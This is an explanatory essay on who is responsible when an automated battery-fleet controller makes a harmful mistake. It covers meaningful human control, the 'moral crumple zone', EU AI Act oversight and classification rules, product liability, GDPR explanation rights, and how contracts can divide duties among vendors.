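Suppose an operator approves 2,000 battery disconnections in an eight-hour shift, about one every 14 seconds, and one of them is a mistake. The grid fails that night, the household has no backup power, and a resident falls on the dark stairs. Calling the operator responsible could mean that the operator caused the fall, deserves blame for it, owes compensation, or can prevent another one.

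The operator helped cause the fall, since rejecting the request would have kept the lights on. The engineer who released the faulty gateway software and the manager who put 2,000 requests in one queue also helped cause it. But a person who helps cause harm deserves blame only if others could reasonably have expected them to act differently. Liability, the legal duty to compensate, can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. For example, an employer usually has to pay for harm that its staff carelessly cause at work. The operator probably can't change the system to prevent a repeat, but an engineer can add the second sensor's reading to the approval screen, and a manager can shorten the queue.

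One mistake is weak evidence of carelessness. A reviewer who judges 99.9% of requests correctly will still get about two in 2,000 wrong. A reviewer who approved one mistaken request did very well if they also stopped 19 others, but if it was the only mistaken request, they may have approved everything without looking. The company needs decision records and planted test faults to tell these cases apart.

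### Meaningful human control

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons systems. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a theory in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons.

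Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for control over a machine. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, its actions must trace back to at least one person who helps design or run it, understands what it can do, and accepts moral responsibility for it.

The mistaken disconnection probably fails both conditions. If someone in the house depends on the battery, that is a strong reason not to disconnect it, but a controller with no information about the household can't respond to that reason. The operator's approval doesn't help if the screen doesn't show that information either. The decision also doesn't trace to the operator in the required sense if nobody told them that the diagnostic model had never been tested with the new gateway software. It might trace to the engineer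 who released the model, if that engineer understood this weakness.

A local rule that disconnects a battery at 60°C can meet both conditions without anyone approving the action. The rule responds to heat, which is the right reason to disconnect, and the engineer who chose the limit understands the rule. On this theory, human approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

The theory is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. The household wants backup power, the grid operator wants electricity and the neighbours want no fires, but the theory's two conditions don't rank these reasons. A company could also nominally satisfy the tracing condition by naming an engineer who understands the system but has no authority to change it. Liu and Xu acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and that its supporters disagree about how to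 apply it. The theory is more useful for examining a design than as a legal test.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest operator takes the blame for an automated system they hardly controlled. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many accounts of the accident still centred on the operators' mistakes.

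Blame is harder to assign when the operator was also careless. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame for not watching the road, as was Uber for relying on one person to stay alert.

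Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is blamed for more than they could control. The operator with 2,000 requests would be in one if the company blamed them for the mistaken disconnection, because they had 14 seconds, no second temperature reading and no power to slow the queue. The term would not apply to an operator who had five minutes, both sensor readings on the screen and the freedom to refuse without penalty, but approved the request without opening it.

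### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act places its oversight duties on organisations, not on individual operators. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
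- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop may be enough. Only remote biometric identification normally needs confirmation by two people.

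The article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. It requires only that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is a weak protection because the bias often persists even after training. For a battery fleet, halting in a safe state would usually require a gradual shutdown.

Article 26 separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An operator who must handle a request every 14 seconds arguably lacks that support.

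The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a controller in November 2027, later copies with the same design are exempt too. A battery company that updates its controller every month may find it hard to tell which update ends the exemption, and it has a reason to delay a major safety improvement that would end it.

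Machinery, including factory robots, now falls under the Machinery Regulation rather than directly under the AI Act. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including human oversight, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The Act already left cars to their own legislation, so Article 14 does not directly cover robotaxis either.

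### What counts as a safety component

In critical infrastructure, an AI system is high-risk only if it is intended to be a safety component. Under the 2026 regulation, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts AI that optimises a factory's energy use, where a failure may only reduce efficiency, with AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown.

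The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the term narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, according to McCann FitzGerald's law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The organisation that uses it must also be a "critical entity", designated by a government under a separate directive. In September 2025, most governments had yet to implement that directive, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*. A battery company without this designation could run the same software as a designated competitor and have no duty under Article 14.

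The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of which AI systems are high-risk. AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights is high-risk because it directly affects road safety, while software that only analyses traffic flow is not, because it doesn't trigger any changes. AI that forecasts electricity demand is out of scope because other systems handle the core safety functions.

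Predictive maintenance of roads and gas pipelines is also out of scope when other safeguards keep working without it. But some predictive maintenance remains in scope, because McCann FitzGerald's list of safety functions includes detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if neglected.

The draft classifies one anomaly detector for electricity grids as high-risk and exempts another. The high-risk one looks for unusual data patterns to support decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution, grid stability and shutdowns. The exempt one also looks for unusual patterns in grid operation, but an operator checks them, and the results may guide later improvements. According to the draft, the exempt detector exists "to enrich the decision-making process" and has no direct safety function.

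The operator's check can't explain the difference between the two detectors. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission says that human involvement does not affect a system's class, because it does not change the system's purpose. A provider may cite human involvement only as evidence that the AI has a minor role, such as preparing material for someone else's assessment. This rule is sensible, because otherwise a company could escape the oversight duty by adding a nominal reviewer.

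The difference may be that the high-risk detector supports immediate decisions about the grid, while the exempt one helps to improve the grid later. However, the draft also exempts a system that warns the control centre of an impending outage so that operators can switch loads, which is an urgent decision about load distribution. It exempts this system because it is only one precaution among several. A provider can't tell from these examples whether the urgency of the decision or the presence of other safeguards matters more.

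The final guidelines could settle this, but they had not been published by early December 2026. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The software vendor blog Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year. They will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, which national authorities should also follow.

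Providers classify their own systems under the supervision of national authorities, but the draft limits how they can avoid the high-risk class. Modules that together influence a decision count as one system, so a company could not avoid this class by splitting a high-risk disconnection system into a diagnostic model, a ranking tool and an agent that sends the command. A disclaimer also does not keep a system out of the class if the provider's marketing promotes a high-risk use.

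A customer can also become the provider. For example, the battery company might buy a forecasting tool and adapt it to decide which overheating batteries to disconnect. If this makes the tool high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system.

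### How much fleet automation escapes

The table applies the draft examples to the battery company, assuming that its government has designated it a critical entity.

| Task of the AI | Closest draft example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Demand forecasts for grid optimisation | Out of scope |
| Booking repairs | Maintenance predictions for gas pipelines | Out of scope while the 60°C cut-off works independently |
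| Warning operators of a power cut | Outage warnings to a control centre | Out of scope |
| Deciding when batteries charge and discharge | None is close | Uncertain |
| Detecting fire risks and disconnecting batteries | Fire alarm control in a data centre | Probably high-risk |

Nearly all the decisions are in the uncertain row. If the optimiser is out of scope, Article 14 covers roughly 100 disconnections a day but none of the 28.8 million plans. If the company is not a critical entity, Article 14 may not cover the disconnections either.

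There is a good argument that the optimiser should count, because the regulation includes optimisation software whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a sudden 1,000 MW swing could cause a blackout. The draft's example of AI that forecasts grid imbalances supports the opposite view. The draft says bad forecasts could mislead electricity traders and affect grid stability, but finds no direct link to harm. The optimiser has a more direct effect because it controls the batteries itself, much as the high-risk traffic system changes the lights.

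Some fleet software may not legally count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so software that only applies a fixed temperature threshold is probably not covered. The status of optimisers is less clear, but the 2026 regulation's list of AI technologies includes systems based on "search and optimisation", which suggests that at least some optimisers qualify.

One argument for a narrow scope is that it avoids unnecessary work. According to the regulation's preamble, the old definition risked classifying more systems as high-risk than their dangers justified. Testing and documenting every demand forecast to the same standard as a fire alarm would leave engineers less time to work on the alarm. More oversight could also overload operators, and it adds little where an independent safety function already works.

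The counterargument is that ordinary optimisation can endanger the grid when a whole fleet acts at once, a danger known from German solar inverters. An independent cut-off in every home doesn't prevent this. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission, in a review in May, noted proposals to extend the critical infrastructure category to systems integral to reliability and continuity, but concluded that it was too early to change the list.

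The narrow scope seems right for most forecasts and repair bookings, but not for software that can move hundreds of megawatts at once. A threshold based on the total power one system controls would fit that risk better than one based on whether the company has been designated. Oversight could consist of testing the limits on the whole fleet and giving an operator a safe way to stop it, without having to approve individual commands.

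### Compensation after harm

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after the sale if the defects are caused by software or updates under their control. They can also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety. If a manufacturer's update disables a battery's temperature cut-off and the house burns down, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the battery was safe when it left the factory. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions can count as a component, so a fleet controller may also fall under the directive.

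The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Under it, a household could claim for a fire that spread from the battery to the house, but not for the battery itself or for missed income from selling power. The resident who fell on the stairs could claim for the injury, but would have to connect it to a defect in the software. If the software worked properly and an operator made a careless decision, the claim would normally depend on national negligence rules.

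Claimants often lack technical evidence, so a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. A company can use good decision records to show that its controller worked correctly, and may struggle to defend itself if it has deleted them. Companies therefore have a reason to keep records even for systems that the AI Act does not cover.

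### Explanations for the people affected

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but excludes the critical infrastructure category. A household whose backup power was cut off may therefore be unable to demand an explanation under this article, although someone refused a loan on the basis of an AI credit score may be able to.

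Data protection law may fill part of this gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If the GDPR permits such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

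In its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) could be sufficient.

A disconnected household would have to show that the decision used personal data and affected it significantly. Readings linked to a home address are probably personal data. Losing backup power for an hour may not be significant, but losing it when someone depends on a breathing machine probably is. The company might reply that an operator approved the disconnection, so it was not solely automated. That reply is weak if the operator approved one request every 14 seconds. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an automated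 score can itself be a decision when someone else relies heavily on it.

### Guidance and binding rules elsewhere

The advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC on AI in operational technology is voluntary, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. A court might still consider the advice when judging whether the company took reasonable care, and a customer can make it binding on a vendor by writing it into a contract.

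California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when one of its driverless cars appears to break a traffic law. Because the notice goes to the manufacturer rather than to the remote agent who last assisted the car, it is harder for the company to use that agent as a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

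The law also requires a dedicated phone line for emergency services and a voice link between each car and a remote human operator. When officials send an emergency message, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. These duties address failures like those in the San Francisco blackout if the company has enough staff to answer calls.

### Dividing duties by contract

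A battery company may buy its fleet controller from a vendor and hire an integrator to connect it to the gateways. If the controller counts as high-risk, the AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Free and open-source tools are exempt from the duty unless they are general-purpose AI models.

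For systems outside the high-risk class, the contract may be the only document that assigns these tasks. DLA Piper recommends that AI contracts cover areas including testing, logging, model updates, failure modes, incident support and audit rights. The table shows one possible way to divide the tasks for the battery fleet.

| Duty | Vendor of the controller | Integrator | Battery company |
|---|---|---|---|
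| Updates | Tests each version and lists known faults | Tests it with every type of gateway | Runs the staged rollout and can refuse the update |
| Records | Keeps old versions available for replay | Records which gateway ran which software | Keeps decision records and handles complaints |
| Oversight | Supplies the override and explains the model's limits | Makes sure that commands and alarms arrive | Provides enough trained operators with authority to stop the fleet |
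| Incidents | Provides an engineer within an hour | Traces faults between systems | Decides whether to stop and informs households |

Each duty should go to an organisation that can carry it out. Making the battery company responsible for errors in a model it cannot inspect would not prevent them, and the vendor can't make sure that operators have enough time. Some failures arise from the way two parties' systems interact. In the gateway example, the vendor's diagnostic model and the gateway software might each pass their own tests, but the model might still misread the new temperature format. The contract should therefore name one party to test the complete path from sensor to command.

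Limits on compensation affect how carefully each party works. If a faulty update costs $20 million in technician visits but the contract limits the vendor's liability to $2 million, the battery company bears 90% of the loss. Suppose an additional test costs the vendor $50,000 and reduces the chance of such a fault from 1% to 0.5%. The test would reduce the expected loss by $100,000, but the vendor's share of that saving is only $10,000, so it has little financial reason to run the test. The battery company could pay for the test, require it in the contract or negotiate a higher limit.

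These terms divide the cost only among the companies. Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract can't take away an injured person's right to compensation. If several companies are liable for the same damage, that person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves.
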